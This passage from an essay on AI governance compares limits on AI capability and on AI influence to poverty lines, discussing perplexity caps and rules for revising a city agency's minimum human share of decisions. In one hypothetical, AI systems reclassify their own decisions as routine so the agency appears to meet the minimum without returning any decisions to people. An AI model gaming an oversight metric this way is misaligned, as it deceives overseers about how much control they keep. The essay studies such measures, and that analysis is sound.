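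In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes too far, because a limit that moves only after a lab passes a demanding test still restrains the lab in the meantime. But that restraint depends on who sets and marks the test. As Constantin points out, the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Until someone settles these points, Downes's description is close to accurate.

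OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a reply, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) welcomes the search for a shared measure but sees drawbacks in this one. Perplexity describes a model after the first stage of training, so it does not reflect what the model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, such as how to solve science problems and write code. A lab could therefore respect a perplexity limit and keep making its models more capable.

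Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studies models whose weights anyone can download. Among those that reason before answering, scores on a general capability index rose about 52 percent as fast at a given perplexity as the best open models' scores rose overall (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). If the leading models gained 10 points in a year, models at a fixed perplexity would gain about 5. Ivanov infers that a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

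A cap like this resembles a poverty line adjusted with the wrong price index, because it stays the same on paper while its real value changes. The estimate of 52 percent is also uncertain here, because it comes from open models, which may differ from the leading private ones, and from a period without a cap. Under a cap, labs would have a strong incentive to put more effort into the stages of development it did not cover, so its real value might change faster.

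Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure influence. The city agency's AI systems could be far below any limit on superintelligence and still make 8,500 of its 10,000 decisions. A capability limit may give people more time to prepare, but it doesn't show whether they are using that time to keep control.

### Revising a threshold of influence

The agency will change what it does and how it keeps records, so it will occasionally need to revise its threshold. The history of poverty lines suggests several rules for doing so.

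When the line changes, the old version should continue alongside the new one for some years, as it did for a while in Britain and still does at the World Bank. In the example, that means reporting that people can overturn 60 percent of the decisions on the old list and 40 percent of those on the new one. An overlap also makes manipulation easier to spot. Suppose officials deleted the 80 decisions on the old list that people could not overturn, arguing that these had become purely technical. The score would then be 120 out of 120, and only the continued old series would show that it had been 180 out of 200.

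Whoever publishes the figures also has to separate changes in measurement from changes in influence. The 90 and 15 percent in the example might come from different records. Suppose the agency improved its log between the two years, and the new log includes 2,000 automatic decisions a year that the old one missed. Suppose also that archives show older software was already making 2,000 such decisions in the first year.

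| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Old log | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 1,500 of 8,000 (19%) |
| New log | 900 of 3,000 (30%) | 1,500 of 10,000 (15%) |

Each row uses one method throughout and so measures a real change. The human share fell by about four-fifths with the old log and by half with the new one. But the new log shows that the agency was already far below the 50 percent minimum at the start, without knowing it. The original figures had seemed to show it falling below the minimum during the period. New survey methods changed India's measured poverty in much the same way, and statisticians could work out the effect only because they had once used both methods side by side. The agency should therefore run both logs for at least a year and keep the raw records.

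Revision dates are best set in advance. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get around it. The pressure to redefine a threshold will be strongest when the agency is about to breach it, so a request for a "technical update" in that year deserves suspicion. Canada now plans to review its poverty basket every five years, but a system that can grow tenfold in that time may need a review every year or two. If the city changes the measure, it should also reconsider any target that depends on it, which the World Bank did not do when it raised its line.

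The last rule is that those whose performance is measured against a line should not control it. In 1968 the US Bureau of the Budget blocked a higher poverty line that would have affected the rules and budgets of federal programmes. AI companies have at least as much at stake. Under the version of the perplexity proposal that Kaplan describes, each lab would individually adopt the common limits and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. Someone outside the lab should decide whether it has reached that milestone.

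Anthropic has announced plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations to monitor its figures on AI-led research and the oversight of AI agents, verify safety practices and report incidents. The evaluators would have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Their work would make the measurements more credible, but it would not determine where to set the threshold. An evaluator who confirms that Claude leads 26 percent of the company's research has no special authority to decide whether that is too much.

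In the imaginary city, managers may want a low threshold because software is cheaper than staff, and officials may want a high minimum share because it protects their jobs. The AI systems could also affect the outcome by sorting decisions into consequential and routine ones, even if they could not change the threshold. If a system reclassified 7,500 of its own 8,500 decisions as routine, the agency would have only 2,500 consequential decisions left. The human share would rise from 15 to 60 percent, and the agency would meet the 50 percent minimum without returning any decisions to people.

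A panel of residents, like the groups that draw up Britain's Minimum Income Standard, could write the definitions and the list, with experts advising on what is feasible. A body outside the agency would then do the counting. For AI more generally, Moon and Boudreaux suggest that organisations such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could treat the make-up of decision-making groups as a measurable part of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.
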